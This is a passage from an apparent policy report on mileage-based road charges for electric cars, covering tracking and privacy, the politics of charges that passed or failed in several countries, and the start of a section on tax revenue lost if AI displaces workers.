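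| Plug-in device without positioning | Distance each day, and sometimes speed and braking | Which days the car was out, and how the driver drove |
| Plug-in device or phone app with satellite positioning | Places and times | Home, workplace, doctor, church |
| The car's own data link | Whatever the manufacturer collects | Depends on what the manufacturer passes on |

Hardly anyone chose the time permit, the most private method. Caltrans' *Evaluation of the California Road Charge Pilot Program* (2017), an independent evaluation for the state's transport department, counts only 88 time permits among 5,129 vehicles. The permits were easy to let lapse. In the last days of the trial, only 41 per cent of the drivers who had chosen them held a valid one, according to *Road Charge Pilot Program*, the final report by CalSTA, the state transport agency.

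Satellite positioning produces far more data than the tax requires. In 2023 California ran another trial, with 283 vehicles, to see whether plug-in devices could tell public roads from private ones. *Road Charge Research Study and Pilot Updates* (Dea-Sanchez, 2025) reports that the devices at first logged each car's position every five seconds, about 24 times a mile. Later they logged it every second, and in September alone they stored nearly 30 million positions, about 105,000 for each vehicle. To charge by odometer, the state would have needed one number from each vehicle.

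The change of interval corrected a mistake by the supplier, which had set the devices to take a reading every five seconds instead of every second as the department had asked. Nobody noticed for two months. The devices collected less data than the state had ordered, but a mistake that made them collect more could have gone unnoticed for just as long.

### What the critics feared

The simplest objection to tracking is that the state shouldn't have the data at all. TheBlaze's *A look at Oregon's program to tax drivers by the mile* (2015) reports that Jeff Kruse, a Republican legislator in Oregon, opposed putting satellite monitors in cars because "the government already knows too much about us as it is". In Britain, Howard Cox of the motorists' campaign FairFuelUK called pay-per-mile a "Big Brother cash grab", according to GB News' *Car tax changes slammed as drivers reject pay-per-mile measures*.

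Others worried about who else would see the data. Volunteers in California's first trial wondered whether the state would use it to write traffic tickets, whether insurers would use it to raise their premiums, and whether it might turn up in a lawsuit. One worried about federal authorities requesting location data without probable cause. Another had used their trial password on a different site that was hacked, and realised that a stranger could have looked up the car's movements. The evaluators found no case in which anyone's data had leaked.

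The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, raised the problem of mission creep, where a government collects data for one purpose and later uses it for others. When Oregon was developing its first system, Jim Whitty, the official in charge, said that the device would receive satellite signals but not transmit or keep a location. According to Willamette Week's *Back-Seat Big Brother?*, the ACLU replied that Oregon's federal grant required the state to test counting rush-hour miles in congested areas separately, perhaps so that it could charge more for them. The device would then need to detect which part of the city a car was in, and when, rather than only whether it was in Oregon.

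More recently, Britain's Department for Transport spent two years studying electric car drivers through mobile phone data, with £602,000 from a government evaluation fund, and concluded that the data was too unreliable for detailed research on charging. Ginny Buckley, who founded the car website Electrifying, says in *Two-year government project tracked EV drivers using their mobile phone data* that many owners will see the tracking as a breach of trust even if the data was anonymous, particularly with a mileage charge on the way. The study had nothing to do with collecting tax, but it makes it harder for ministers to say they have no interest in where people drive.

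In a debate about car insurance priced by the mile, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, proposed using odometers to count miles. It argued that odometers already measure mileage well and resist tampering, so satellite or wireless surveillance is unnecessary. Britain and Hawaii have since based their mileage charges on odometer readings, and Vermont plans to.

### How Oregon and Britain answered

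The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 810* (2013) requires the transport department to let drivers choose among several ways of reporting miles, at least one of them without location technology. Whitty called that choice critical for winning broad support, according to Roll Call's *Oregon Eases Privacy Fears About Mileage-Based Highway Tax* (2013). The ACLU had asked what would happen if the charge became compulsory. After legislators assured it that drivers could still avoid satellite tracking, its Oregon legislative director said the group felt good about the programme, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Taxing by the Mile, Not the Gallon* (2015).

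Oregon also limits what happens to the detailed records, which stay with the private account companies. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Confidentiality* requires the companies to destroy records of location and daily mileage within 30 days of the end of payment processing, a billing dispute or an investigation into non-payment, whichever comes last. Drivers can inspect, correct and delete their data, and companies must answer these requests within five working days. Police can get records only in defined circumstances, and the deletion rule limits how far back a warrant can reach.

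The rules have two exceptions. A company can keep the records if the driver agrees, and it can keep records without names for research and traffic management. The first exception may matter more than it seems, because companies have reason to ask drivers to agree. In California's first trial, they offered trip logs, driving scores and a feature for finding a parked car, all of which depend on detailed data. Under the second exception, a record without a name can still identify someone if it shows a trip from the same house to the same office every morning.

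Streetsblog USA reports that Oregon has gone ten years without a reported breach. But the programme has never had many more than a thousand vehicles, so attackers have had little reason to target it. The compulsory charge should cover more than 580,000 vehicles by 2031.

Using private companies makes it harder for the state to follow drivers, but it doesn't prevent breaches, and it means more organizations hold the data. California checked its suppliers' security in 2016, and CalSTA's report says they all passed. According to the independent evaluation, however, SmartCar, which connected the trial to cars' own data links, had no documented security or access-control policies. The evaluators didn't consider these gaps critical in a trial, but they would surely be critical in a compulsory tax.

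Britain went further and decided not to collect location data. For drivers who choose to have their cars send mileage automatically, the UK government says it will seek only the data it needs to run the tax. Many respondents to its consultation were happy with an automatic link if it left out location, journey history and driving behaviour. A car's own systems may hold all three and more, and ICO's *Connected transport*, from Britain's data protection regulator, predicts that future vehicles will monitor drivers' faces for fatigue. The government has yet to define the link, and drivers' privacy will depend heavily on how narrowly it does so.

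The British approach protects privacy better than Oregon's, since nobody can steal, subpoena or reuse data that doesn't exist, but it is worse in other ways.

### What privacy costs

Without location data, Britain can't exempt the 2 per cent of car mileage that people drive abroad. If electric cars match that average, about £22 million of the £1.1 billion the charge should raise in its first year will come from driving abroad.

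American states can refund charges for miles driven elsewhere, but checking the claims by hand is slow. California's first trial processed 13 practice refunds, and each took about half an hour. At Oregon's 2 cents a mile, a driver can claim $12 for a 600-mile trip outside the state, which is probably less than it costs to pay an official to check the claim. If one in ten of Oregon's 580,000 drivers made one claim a year, and each took as long as in California, checking them would take about 29,000 hours, or roughly 16 full-time jobs.

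Location data is also expensive to collect. The devices in California's 2023 trial cost $36.92 a month each, but saved rural drivers only 18 cents a month in charges on private roads. The state expects the devices to cost much less in a large programme. Dea-Sanchez's report suggests assuming that rural residents drive a certain share of their miles on private roads and not charging for those miles. Britain could probably do something similar for Northern Ireland, where drivers often cross the border.

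The UK government also cites privacy as a reason for charging all plug-in hybrids 1.5 pence a mile, however much petrol they burn. The Campaign for Better Transport thinks tracking technology could make the charge fairer, according to Auto Express' *Govt could track plug-in hybrid cars to make pay-per-mile tax fair*. If a hybrid covered 27.6 per cent of its miles on electricity and its owner paid 3 pence a mile for only those miles, the bill for 8,500 miles would be about £70 instead of £127.50. But a car that counts its electric and petrol miles separately could report two totals a year without revealing where it had been.

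### The trade-off with congestion charging

The largest drawback of not recording where people drive is that a government can't charge more on crowded roads. A driver who joins a queue delays everyone behind. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, finds that the cost of these delays varies hugely by time and place and that fuel duty reflects it poorly. A flat mileage charge reflects it no better than fuel duty does.

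Suppose a government replaced a flat 3 pence a mile with 2 pence on quiet roads and 12 pence on crowded ones. If a tenth of all miles were on crowded roads, and nobody changed their habits, it would raise the same amount:

(90% × 2p) + (10% × 12p) = 3p a mile

Someone who drives 8,500 miles a year, all on quiet roads, would pay £170. Someone who drives the same distance, half of it in rush-hour traffic, would pay £595 and have a good reason to travel at another time or take the train. Under the flat charge, both pay £255, so the charge gives neither of them a reason to avoid rush hour.

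The best-known British estimate of the benefits of charging by time and place comes from Rod Eddington's 2006 transport review for the government, which put them at up to £28 billion a year by 2025 for a well-targeted national scheme. Most of that would be the value of time saved in traffic, so it isn't directly comparable with the £1.9 billion in revenue that Britain's flat charge should raise in 2030-31. The estimate also depends on old forecasts of traffic and of how drivers would respond. But even a quarter of £28 billion would be several times the revenue from the flat charge.

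Economists who want congestion charges disagree about how much a simple mileage charge helps. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *A road map for motoring taxation* says a flat tax per kilometre could be a step towards road pricing that varies by time and location. *Miles Ahead* (2022), from the British think tank the Social Market Foundation, lists the loss of control over congestion as a key drawback of a simplified scheme. ITS UK's *Smarter eVED Scheme* (2025) argues for charging by time and place from the start, though ITS UK is the trade body for transport technology and represents companies that could supply the equipment.

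Starting with odometer readings makes it hard to move to a varying charge later, because drivers who have only ever sent in one reading a year would first have to accept a new device or data link. If ministers have promised never to charge by location, they would also have to break that promise.

A government might not need to follow every car to charge for congestion, though. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank that works on living standards, estimates in *New road duty needed to avoid electric vehicle roll-out putting pressure* that 81 per cent of congestion is in large towns and cities. A city can charge cars for entering a zone and use cameras to check number plates, as London does. The cameras record which cars entered and when, but not the rest of their journeys. The foundation would still prefer to run these charges through a national road duty, because cameras around each zone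 are expensive.

Engineers have also worked on ways to charge by location without telling the government where people go. Harle and Beresford (2005), in *Keeping Big Brother Off the Road*, argued that national road pricing need not conflict with privacy. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe a "thick-client" system, in which a device in the car works out which jurisdiction it is in, records the miles and sends only a small part of that data to the government. In principle, the same device could store the price for each road and send only the amount owed.

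The bill is hard to check if the government never sees the journey. The government can't easily tell a correct total from one sent by a device that someone has tampered with, and a driver who disputes a charge may have to reveal the trips behind it. Drivers would also have to believe that the device sends only a total, and those who distrust the government most are the least likely to believe it.

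### Is privacy the real objection?

People who try mileage charges seem fairly relaxed about privacy. In Oregon, more than 75 per cent of volunteers had chosen an option with satellite positioning by August 2016 (Dawid, 2016, *Is Privacy Overrated as a Concern for Mileage Fees?*). In California's first trial, 72 per cent of the vehicles still reporting at the end used location-based methods.

But volunteers are a poor guide to everyone else, because people who fear tracking are less likely to sign up. By late 2015 only 940 people had joined Oregon's programme, which had room for 5,000. Pew Charitable Trusts reports that some people stayed away because of privacy concerns and others just didn't want to get involved.

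| Evidence from California | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 2016-17 | 2,748 volunteers in the final survey | 4% had a privacy concern during the trial; about 30% felt they had sacrificed privacy to take part |
| Rural survey, March 2023 | 500 rural residents | 38% liked the idea at first; fewer did after hearing about a device that sends location data |
| Rural trial, 2023 | 215 volunteers in the final survey | Most trusted the privacy protections; 74% preferred the charge to the gas tax |

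The 4 per cent figure probably understates the worry. About half the volunteers couldn't say whether they were satisfied with how the trial protected their privacy, and some in the focus groups said they would worry more if the charge were real. The trial lasted nine months and used pretend payments, and the state promised to delete the data within 30 days of its end.

The trials also don't show that people worry less about tracking once they have tried a mileage charge. The first trial surveyed 3,529 people beforehand, and by the end the share who thought a mileage charge fairer than the gas tax had risen by about 7 points, to 73 per cent. That result concerns fairness rather than tracking, and the participants had volunteered. The rural trial's high ratings also come from volunteers, whom the state paid up to $250 each.

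The survey of 500 rural residents is better evidence, because they hadn't signed up to try anything. Their opinion of the charge improved when they heard more about it, then fell below where it had started when they heard about the location device. This strongly suggests that tracking itself puts people off. Still, more than a third said they would prefer the location device, mostly to save money or avoid paperwork.

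Dea-Sanchez's report concludes that rural Californians would generally choose privacy over lower taxes. The trial was a weak test of that, because the tax saving turned out to be about $2 a year, and many people who would refuse to share their location for that amount might do it for $200.

Other answers suggest that privacy isn't the only objection. Many rural residents thought the state wasted the road money it already had. Most also preferred a system that charged only electric and hybrid cars by the mile, although the state's figures suggest that staying on the gas tax would cost them more. In a 2022 Minnesota study, support for a mileage charge rose from 32 to 64 per cent after people learned how the fuel tax works and why its revenue is falling, according to Reason Foundation's *Building public trust in mileage-based road funding*. Support rose even though the explanation did nothing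 to protect privacy. Reason favours these charges, and people often become more supportive after hearing one side of a case, so the lasting effect is probably smaller.

Britain is the closest example of opposition to a mileage charge after a government has ruled out tracking. Its consultation still drew objections, mainly about cost, paperwork and electric car sales. The people who responded don't represent all drivers, but the promise not to track them seems to have led few to drop their objections.

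Privacy therefore looks like a real objection, but only one of several for most people. Some probably cite it because they dislike the tax, and Cox's phrase combines the two complaints. For others, fear of tracking and fear of waste may come from the same distrust of government, which offering a choice of devices can't do much to reduce. A better test of how much privacy matters would describe the same charge to two random groups and mention location tracking to only one of them.

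## Why did some charges pass and others fail?

Iceland's parliament moved every vehicle onto a distance charge with one law in December 2025. Britain started planning a similar charge twenty years earlier but gave up after more than 1.8 million people signed a petition against it. A charge should be easier to pass if few people would pay it at first, if it replaces another tax, or if the money is for roads, but each of these explanations fits only some of the attempts.

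| Attempt | Who would pay | Tax cut in return | Stated purpose | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, road pricing, 2005-07 | All drivers | Suggested, never promised | Less congestion | Dropped after the petition |
| Netherlands, 2009-10 | All drivers | Purchase tax and annual car tax | Transport | Dropped after the government fell |
| Victoria, 2021-23 | About 15,000 owners | None | Road funding | Struck down in court |
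| Washington State, 2025 | Electric and hybrid cars first | Credit for fuel tax | Roads | Bills did not pass |
| Oregon, mileage charge, 2025 | Electric and hybrid cars | $145 annual surcharge | Roads | Starts July 2027 |
| Oregon, tax and fee rises, 2025 | Almost everyone | None | Roads and public transport | Rejected by voters |
| Iceland, 2025 | All drivers | Fuel tax | Replacing fuel tax | In force |
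| Britain, eVED, 2025 | Electric and plug-in hybrid cars | None | General budget | Starts April 2028 |
| New South Wales | Electric and plug-in hybrid cars | None | Road upkeep | Postponed to July 2028 |
| US federal fee, 2026 | Electric and plug-in hybrid cars | None | Highway Trust Fund | Still before Congress |

### Plans to charge every driver

In 2005 Britain's transport secretary, Alistair Darling, proposed charging every driver by distance, at a price that varied by road and time of day. His department had studied rates from 2 pence a mile on quiet roads to £1.34 on the busiest roads at rush hour. Ministers suggested the charge could replace fuel duty and the annual car tax, but never committed to cutting either by a particular amount.

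Peter Roberts, a motorist from Telford, started a petition against the plan on the prime minister's website. It had more than 1.8 million signatures when it closed in February 2007. In it, Roberts objected to tracking, but he also argued that fuel tax already charged people more if they drove more. This was a fair point in 2007, when nearly every car ran on petrol or diesel. Electric cars have since made it much weaker, which helps to explain why a British government could propose eVED in 2025.

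Ministers dropped the national plan and encouraged cities to introduce congestion charges instead. Greater Manchester's leaders offered nearly £3 billion of transport improvements alongside a charge, but 79 per cent of voters rejected the package in December 2008.

The Dutch government made a firmer offer in a bill of November 2009, which would have abolished both the annual car tax and the purchase tax on new cars. Drivers would instead have paid an average of 3 euro cents a kilometre from 2012, rising to 6.7 cents by 2018. The transport ministry calculated that nearly six in ten drivers would pay less. The plan was still controversial, partly because every car would have carried a satellite device.

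The Dutch government fell in February 2010 over its military mission in Afghanistan, and the next government dropped the charge. A later coalition agreed in 2021 on a simpler charge from 2030 that would not vary by time or place, but this stalled when the coalition collapsed in 2023. A charge on every car takes years to prepare, so the government that proposes it may well be out of office before it takes effect.

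Iceland offered drivers much the same exchange as the Netherlands had, and succeeded. It had the advantages of being small and isolated, and its drivers saw the benefit at once in cheaper fuel. Dutch drivers would have had to wait years for the full exchange and trust a future government to complete it.

### A charge on 15,000 drivers in Victoria

The Australian state of Victoria charged only electric and plug-in hybrid cars. From July 2021, their owners sent in odometer readings and paid 2.5 Australian cents a kilometre for an electric car or 2 cents for a plug-in hybrid. Green Career's *EV tax deemed invalid* reports that the charge affected about 15,000 owners. It raised A$1.2 million in its first year and A$3.9 million in its second, according to Gaton's *Victoria EV road tax decision* (2023). The second-year revenue was about A$260 per owner.

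This group was too small to have much power at elections, but two of its members, Christopher Vanderstock and Kathleen Davies, took the state to court. They argued that the charge was an excise, a kind of tax that only Australia's national parliament may impose. Victoria replied that it was taxing the activity of driving, not goods.

The High Court of Australia's *Vanderstock & Anor v State of Victoria* (2023) summarises the ruling of 18 October 2023. Under section 90 of the constitution, the power to impose excise duties belongs exclusively to the national parliament, known as the Commonwealth Parliament. The court defined an excise as an inland tax on goods, and asked two questions to decide whether the charge was one:

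1. Does the tax have a close relation to making, selling, distributing or consuming goods?
2. Does the tax affect the goods as articles of commerce?

The majority answered yes to both. The amount owed depended on how far an owner drove the car, and the charge tended to affect demand for such cars. This result required the court to overrule its own 1974 decision that a tax on consuming goods was not an excise.

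The second answer is awkward for any state that wants to try again. Campaigners against these charges say they put people off buying electric cars, and the court treated that effect as evidence that the charge was an excise.

Four High Court judges ruled against Victoria and three for it, as CarExpert's *Victoria weighs next steps after High Court strikes down road user charge* reports, so the outcome was hard to predict. Every other state and both mainland territories had supported Victoria in court, while the Commonwealth had supported the drivers. The Commonwealth collects fuel excise, so it was losing revenue as Australians switched to electric cars, and Victoria's charge would have sent the replacement revenue to a state.

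Victoria agreed to refund about A$7 million, including interest, according to Carsales' *Victorian government to refund unconstitutional EV tax* (2023). Weeks before the ruling, the state's ombudsman had found a "range of failures" and said officials had administered the charge unfairly, according to Carsales' *Victoria’s EV road-user tax ‘unfairly’ administered*. The ombudsman took no view on whether the charge was a good idea.

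### Australia since the ruling

The ruling left only the national government clearly able to impose such a charge. In August 2025 the federal treasurer, Jim Chalmers, said only electric car drivers would pay, because he did not want a "double tax" on petrol cars (The Nightly, *Jim Chalmers says future road user charge to ‘focus’ on EV vehicles*). The next month he and the state treasurers agreed on principles for reform, including that reforms should not deter people from buying electric cars (Australian Treasury, *Joint statement from Treasurers on road user charging*, 2025).

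A charge on electric cars alone probably could not meet that principle in full. A government could start with a low rate, but the charge would then raise little money in its early years. The promise in the same statement to phase in any changes suggests this approach.

The oil shock of 2026 then gave ministers a reason to wait. They halved fuel excise for three months from 1 April, and electric cars had reached 14.6 per cent of sales in March. People had expected the government to announce a road user charge in the May budget, but Smy's *Australia delays EV road user charge slammed as 'thinly veiled tax'* reports that the transport minister, Catherine King, saw no clear path for one through parliament and said it "may not be the time for it right now".

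New South Wales, the most populous state, kept planning its own charge. Dudley-Nicholson's *Electric car tax looms for one state unless PM steps in* reports that in July the state's treasurer, Daniel Mookhey, said the charge would start in July 2027 unless the federal government stepped in. The state had legal advice on surviving a challenge, and its working group on how drivers would pay had yet to report.

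Mookhey delayed the charge on 4 December. The Queenslander's *One state hits the brakes on electric vehicle road tax* (2026) reports that it will now start in July 2028 at the earliest. Electric car drivers were due to pay 3.095 cents a kilometre and plug-in hybrid drivers 2.476 cents. A parliamentary inquiry had recommended turning the charge into a licence fee and varying it by a vehicle's size, weight and emissions.

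A licence fee might fall outside the court's definition of an excise, but this will remain uncertain until someone challenges the fee. The more closely the fee follows the distance driven, the more it resembles the charge that the court struck down. The state plans to hold a public review with advice from constitutional lawyers, according to Crosby's *EV road charge pushed back to 2028* (2026).

The forecasts for New South Wales show how quickly the number of payers would have grown. The state expected A$64 million in the first year and A$440 million over three. Another forecast, in AAP's *State urged to pump the brakes on electric car charge*, gives A$214 million for the first two. Together they imply:

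| Year of the charge | Expected revenue |
|---|---|
| First | A$64 million |
| Second | A$150 million |
| Third | A$226 million |

Some of the jump in revenue after the first year could come from drivers who start paying partway through that year. But if revenue mostly follows the number of cars, each year of delay adds tens of thousands of drivers who bought an electric car without paying the charge.

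### Oregon's mileage charge and the tax vote

Oregon offers the clearest comparison, because a single 2025 law both made the mileage charge compulsory and raised taxes on nearly everyone. The tax and fee rises went to a referendum, but the mileage charge did not.

Democrats narrowly passed the law without any Republican votes. It would have raised the petrol tax by 6 cents a gallon, increased title and registration fees, and temporarily raised a payroll tax that funds public transport. Transportation Investment Advocacy Center's *Latest move in Oregon leaves transportation funding in limbo* (2026) puts the expected revenue at $4.3 billion over ten years.

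Two Republican legislators and the director of the Taxpayer Association of Oregon filed a petition to put the increases to a vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Increase to Gas Tax, Payroll Tax, and Vehicle Registration Fees Referendum*. Nearly 250,000 people signed it. Voters rejected the increases on 19 May 2026, with more than 83 per cent against in early returns reported by OPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster. Democrats usually win in Oregon, so many of their supporters must have voted no.

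Axios' *Oregon gas tax defeat leaves road funding crisis unresolved* (2026) reports that Governor Tina Kotek blamed the defeat on the Iran war and the price of petrol, while the Republican leader in the state's House said people could not afford higher taxes. It adds that Kotek and other supporters did little visible campaigning.

The price of petrol can't be the whole explanation. It averaged $5.34 a gallon in Oregon that week, $1.38 more than a year before, according to Salem Reporter's *Oregon voters overwhelmingly rejecting hikes to gas tax and vehicle fees*. But the same article says voters there have rejected petrol tax rises more than five times since 1928, and most of those votes can't have coincided with an oil shock.

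The tax increase was also surprisingly small compared with the rise in oil prices, although it was the only one of the two that voters could refuse. Someone who drives 11,000 miles a year at 25 miles per gallon would have paid about $26 more a year in petrol tax, while the higher oil price was costing the same driver about $600.

An electric car owner who drives 11,000 miles a year will owe $220 under the mileage charge, $75 more than under the surcharge it replaces. That increase is nearly three times the $26, but the petition didn't include the mileage charge. The organisers probably saw little to gain from including it, since most people who sign a petition about petrol tax don't own an electric car and may well think that those who do should pay.

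Washington, just to the north, shows how much depends on whether voters get a say. In 2025 its legislature considered but didn't pass bills to charge drivers 2.6 cents a mile, starting with electric cars and hybrids and later including most petrol cars. Legislators instead raised the petrol tax by 6 cents a gallon, the same amount as in Oregon, and the increase took effect that July without a referendum.

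In early 2026, California politicians disputed a bill to collect research and recommendations on a mileage charge. The bill imposed no charge, but Republicans attacked it as a step towards taxing drivers by the mile. A study is easy to attack because the state cannot point to a rate or tax cut, and opponents can suggest whatever figure they like.

### The proposed US federal fee

The House's highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would charge owners of electric cars a federal fee of $130 a year and owners of plug-in hybrids $35. Sam Graves, the Republican committee chairman, wrote the bill with the committee's senior Democrat, Rick Larsen.

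The fee would rise by $5 every two years from 2029 until it reaches $150 for electric cars and $50 for plug-in hybrids, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress could soon impose a $130 annual fee on electric vehicle owners* (2026). That should roughly keep up with 2 per cent annual inflation until about 2035. The electric car fee would then stay at $150 and lose value to inflation, as the 18.4-cent petrol tax has. Heavy commercial trucks and farm vehicles would be exempt, according to CCJ's *Trucking fleets exempt from proposed EV fee*.

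Graves calls the fee a "fair share". The fee would be the Highway Trust Fund's first new source of revenue in more than thirty years, but a small one. If six million electric cars paid $130 each, the fund would receive $780 million, about 2.5 per cent of the $31 billion gap between its tax receipts and its spending in 2025. Roll Call's *CBO* (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects large shortfalls even with the fee.

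The committee approved the bill on 22 May after rejecting or setting aside Democrats' amendments on the fee, according to Picon's *Committee approves highway bill after sparring over EV fees, climate repeals* (2026). A fee on a small group won support from both parties' leaders on the committee, although raising the petrol tax would probably have closed more of the gap. An extra six cents a gallon on roughly 180 billion gallons of petrol and diesel a year would raise about $11 billion, fourteen times as much as the fee.

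The fee has opponents in both parties too, according to Bloomberg Government's *EV Fee to Subsidize Highway Trust Fund Draws Ire From Lawmakers* (2026). Congress put off the highway bill in September, when the House voted 370 to 48 for an extension until 11 December, according to Kimble (2026) of the Wisconsin road builders' association. The AASHTO Journal's *House Passes Senate CR to Extend Federal Gov’t Funding* reports that Graves said he still wanted to pass the full bill before this Congress ends.

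Congress was still considering the fee on 12 November, according to Scripps News. If the bill doesn't pass by early January, when the new Congress begins, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Which explanations do votes and surveys support?

The explanation with the strongest evidence is that people accept a charge more readily when others pay it. Rural Californians preferred to charge only electric and hybrid cars by the mile, which fits this pattern. Oregon's petition and the laws in Victoria and Britain fit it too.

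But having few payers isn't enough for a charge to pass. Electric cars are only about 2 per cent of Australia's vehicles, yet governments there keep postponing a charge on them. Their main worry seems to be that it would slow sales, which can concern a minister even if few voters object.

Replacing another tax with the new charge worked in Iceland but failed in the Netherlands. It probably works better when the old tax ends the day the new charge starts. Oregon's charge also replaces the $145 surcharge, but too few drivers pay that surcharge for the exchange to have mattered much politically.

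The effect of earmarking for roads is harder to judge. American polls have found for years that people are much more willing to accept a petrol tax rise if they are told that the money will maintain roads. The best test in an election is probably California's. The state raised its petrol tax by 12 cents a gallon in 2017, and in June 2018, 81 per cent of voters approved a constitutional amendment that reserved the new transport money for transport. That November, 57 per cent voted against repealing the tax rise.

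California's increase was twice the size of Oregon's, and voters kept it. Earmarking can't fully explain the difference, because Oregon's constitution already reserves petrol tax for roads. California's construction companies and unions also paid for a large campaign to keep the tax, while Ballotpedia found no campaign for a yes vote in Oregon. Manchester's leaders promised to spend billions on transport and lost heavily. Apparently, a government that relies on earmarking also needs somebody to campaign for the charge and voters who believe the promise will last.

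The timing of a vote also matters. Stockholm ran its congestion charge for seven months in 2006 before holding a referendum. Most residents had opposed the charge in advance, but a narrow majority voted to keep it. Manchester held its vote without a trial. A trial of a flat mileage charge might change fewer minds, because drivers would not see traffic thin as they did in Stockholm.

### The case against charging electric cars now

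Opponents can accept that electric car drivers should eventually help to pay for roads. Their best argument is that the charge raises little money now and could do lasting harm to a market that is still small. With electric cars at 2 per cent of the fleet, almost all road revenue will come from other drivers whatever the government decides.

In the United States, Congress could raise far more by increasing the frozen petrol tax than by charging a fee on electric cars. A higher petrol tax would also encourage drivers to burn less petrol, whereas the fee would encourage them to burn more. NRDC (2026) and six other environmental groups wrote to Congress that the proposed fees would penalise choices that a well-functioning market should encourage.

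Fuel tax also makes drivers pay something for pollution, even if governments introduced it to pay for roads. An electric car wears out the road but has no exhaust, so charging it as much per kilometre as a petrol car ignores the difference in pollution. *Fairer Roads 2026* (2026), by the Australian think tank the McKell Institute, warns that a charge on electric cars alone could leave their drivers paying more per kilometre than petrol hybrid drivers.

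The rate planned in New South Wales would do that. Australia's fuel excise is normally about 52 cents a litre, so for each kilometre the drivers compare like this:

| Car | Tax per km |
|---|---|
| Petrol hybrid, 4 litres per 100 km | 2.1 cents |
| Electric car, planned New South Wales rate | 3.1 cents |
| Petrol car, 7 litres per 100 km | 3.6 cents |

The charge could also fall on people with little choice about how far they drive. Witnesses told the New South Wales inquiry that ride-share and delivery drivers would be among the hardest hit.

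Supporters answer that waiting has drawbacks too. Robert Giltinan of the NRMA, a motoring organisation, told the inquiry that "the further we delay it, the harder it becomes to implement it", according to AAP's *Tax all cars*. He also denied that the fee would hold back sales. That view has some support from New Zealand, where electric car sales fell sharply and then recovered with a charge in place.

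The dispute is therefore about when a government should start. In August 2025 the Electric Vehicle Council, an industry body, said in *EVC responds to road user charge discussion* that reforms should apply only once electric cars reached 30 per cent of new sales. By mid-2026 it was telling the inquiry to wait until electric cars made up 30 per cent of the national fleet. They were then 23 per cent of new sales, so the first condition could be met within a year or two, while the second could take a decade or more.

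If a government waits until electric cars make up 30 per cent of the fleet, it will have to start charging about fifteen times as large a share of drivers as it would today. The council may be right that an early charge slows sales, but drivers who have paid nothing for ten years will see the charge as a loss. There would also be enough of them to do what Oregon's petrol drivers did.

Starting with a low rate would avoid some of this. If New South Wales charged 1 cent a kilometre in 2028, someone who drives 12,000 km a year would pay A$120 instead of A$371, and buyers would know that the cost was coming. The council itself wants governments to phase in a charge as the market matures, with a lower rate per kilometre for electric cars than for cars that emit more. A later government would still have to raise the rate, and ministers in Britain and New Zealand have found it easy to cancel planned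 increases.

The Australian Electric Vehicle Association, which represents owners, prefers to charge every vehicle (AEVA, *Treasurers*, 2025), and the McKell Institute also proposes a universal charge. A universal charge would answer most of the complaints about fairness, because petrol drivers would pay by distance as well and a carbon tax could deal with pollution separately, as in Iceland. But Australian ministers would have to charge the petrol drivers whom Chalmers has promised to leave alone.

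## How much tax revenue could AI cost if it displaces workers?

Estimates of the loss range from almost nothing to about 15 per cent of a country's tax revenue over ten years, and supporting the people who lose their jobs could nearly double the cost. Fuel duty forecasters can count the electric cars already on the road, but economists who study wage taxes have to assume how many workers AI will replace and where the money firms save on wages will go.

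### From wages to profits

If a firm replaces a worker with software and its sales hold up, the money it saves on the wage becomes profit. The government stops collecting income tax and social contributions on the wage. It collects more corporation tax, plus some tax when shareholders receive dividends or sell their shares. Governments usually tax profits less than wages, so total revenue falls. As a formula:

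tax on incomes = GDP × (labour share × effective rate on wages + profit share × effective rate on profits)

The OBR worked through a severe example in July 2026. It supposed that wages and salaries fall from 40 per cent of GDP in 2030-31 to 20 per cent in 2075-76, and that profits rise to match, while GDP grows exactly as it would have done anyway. Its effective rates give this result:

| | Change in share of GDP | Effective rate | Change in tax, % of GDP |
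|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | −20 points | 46% | −9.2 |
| Profits | +20 points | 27% | +5.4 |
| Net | 0 | | −3.8 |

Existing taxes on profits recover about 59 per cent of the lost wage tax. Total tax still falls by a tenth, from about 38 per cent of GDP to just over 34.

That loss reflects a large fall in pay's share of GDP. The OBR expects the economy to grow by about 1½ per cent a year, so GDP would nearly double between 2030-31 and 2075-76, while total pay after inflation would end up about the same. The OBR places this fall at the upper end of what economists have studied, although Korinek and Lockwood have considered a larger one.

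The 46 per cent rate probably overstates the tax on wages. If the true rate were 40 per cent, the net loss would be 2.6 per cent of GDP instead of 3.8.

### Which workers lose their jobs

An average rate hides large differences between workers. At Britain's present tax rates, this is what happens if AI replaces one person and the employer's whole saving becomes profit, taxed at the main corporation tax rate of 25 per cent:

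| | £30,000 job | £100,000 job |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax and National Insurance lost | £8,630 | £45,690 |
| Employer's saving, including its own National Insurance | £33,750 | £114,250 |
| Extra corporation tax | £8,440 | £28,560 |
| Net loss to the government | £190 | £17,130 |

The government loses almost nothing on the lower-paid job, because the personal allowance and lower tax bands keep the tax on it close to 25 per cent, but it loses a lot on the higher-paid one. Tax on dividends would slightly reduce both losses.

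Generative AI is good at office work, much of which pays well. In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a report for RAND, Price and Suresh (2026) simulate how replacing workers with AI would affect US federal revenue, 84 per cent of which came from individual income and payroll taxes in 2024. They conclude that losing highly paid white-collar jobs would reduce revenue disproportionately. Corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour.

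AI could also raise revenue by making high earners richer. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) models two scenarios in which AI speeds up growth in the United States. In the first, everyone's income rises by the same proportion. In the second, all the extra income goes to the top fifth of households. The federal budget improves more in the second scenario, because the top fifth pays an average federal tax rate of 25.9 per cent, against 20.6 per cent for all households. So the effect on tax revenue depends on whether AI makes highly paid people more productive or replaces them.

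### Where the profits go

The most generous assumption in the OBR's scenario is that existing taxes apply to all the extra profits, but the OBR lists gains that accrue offshore as a risk.

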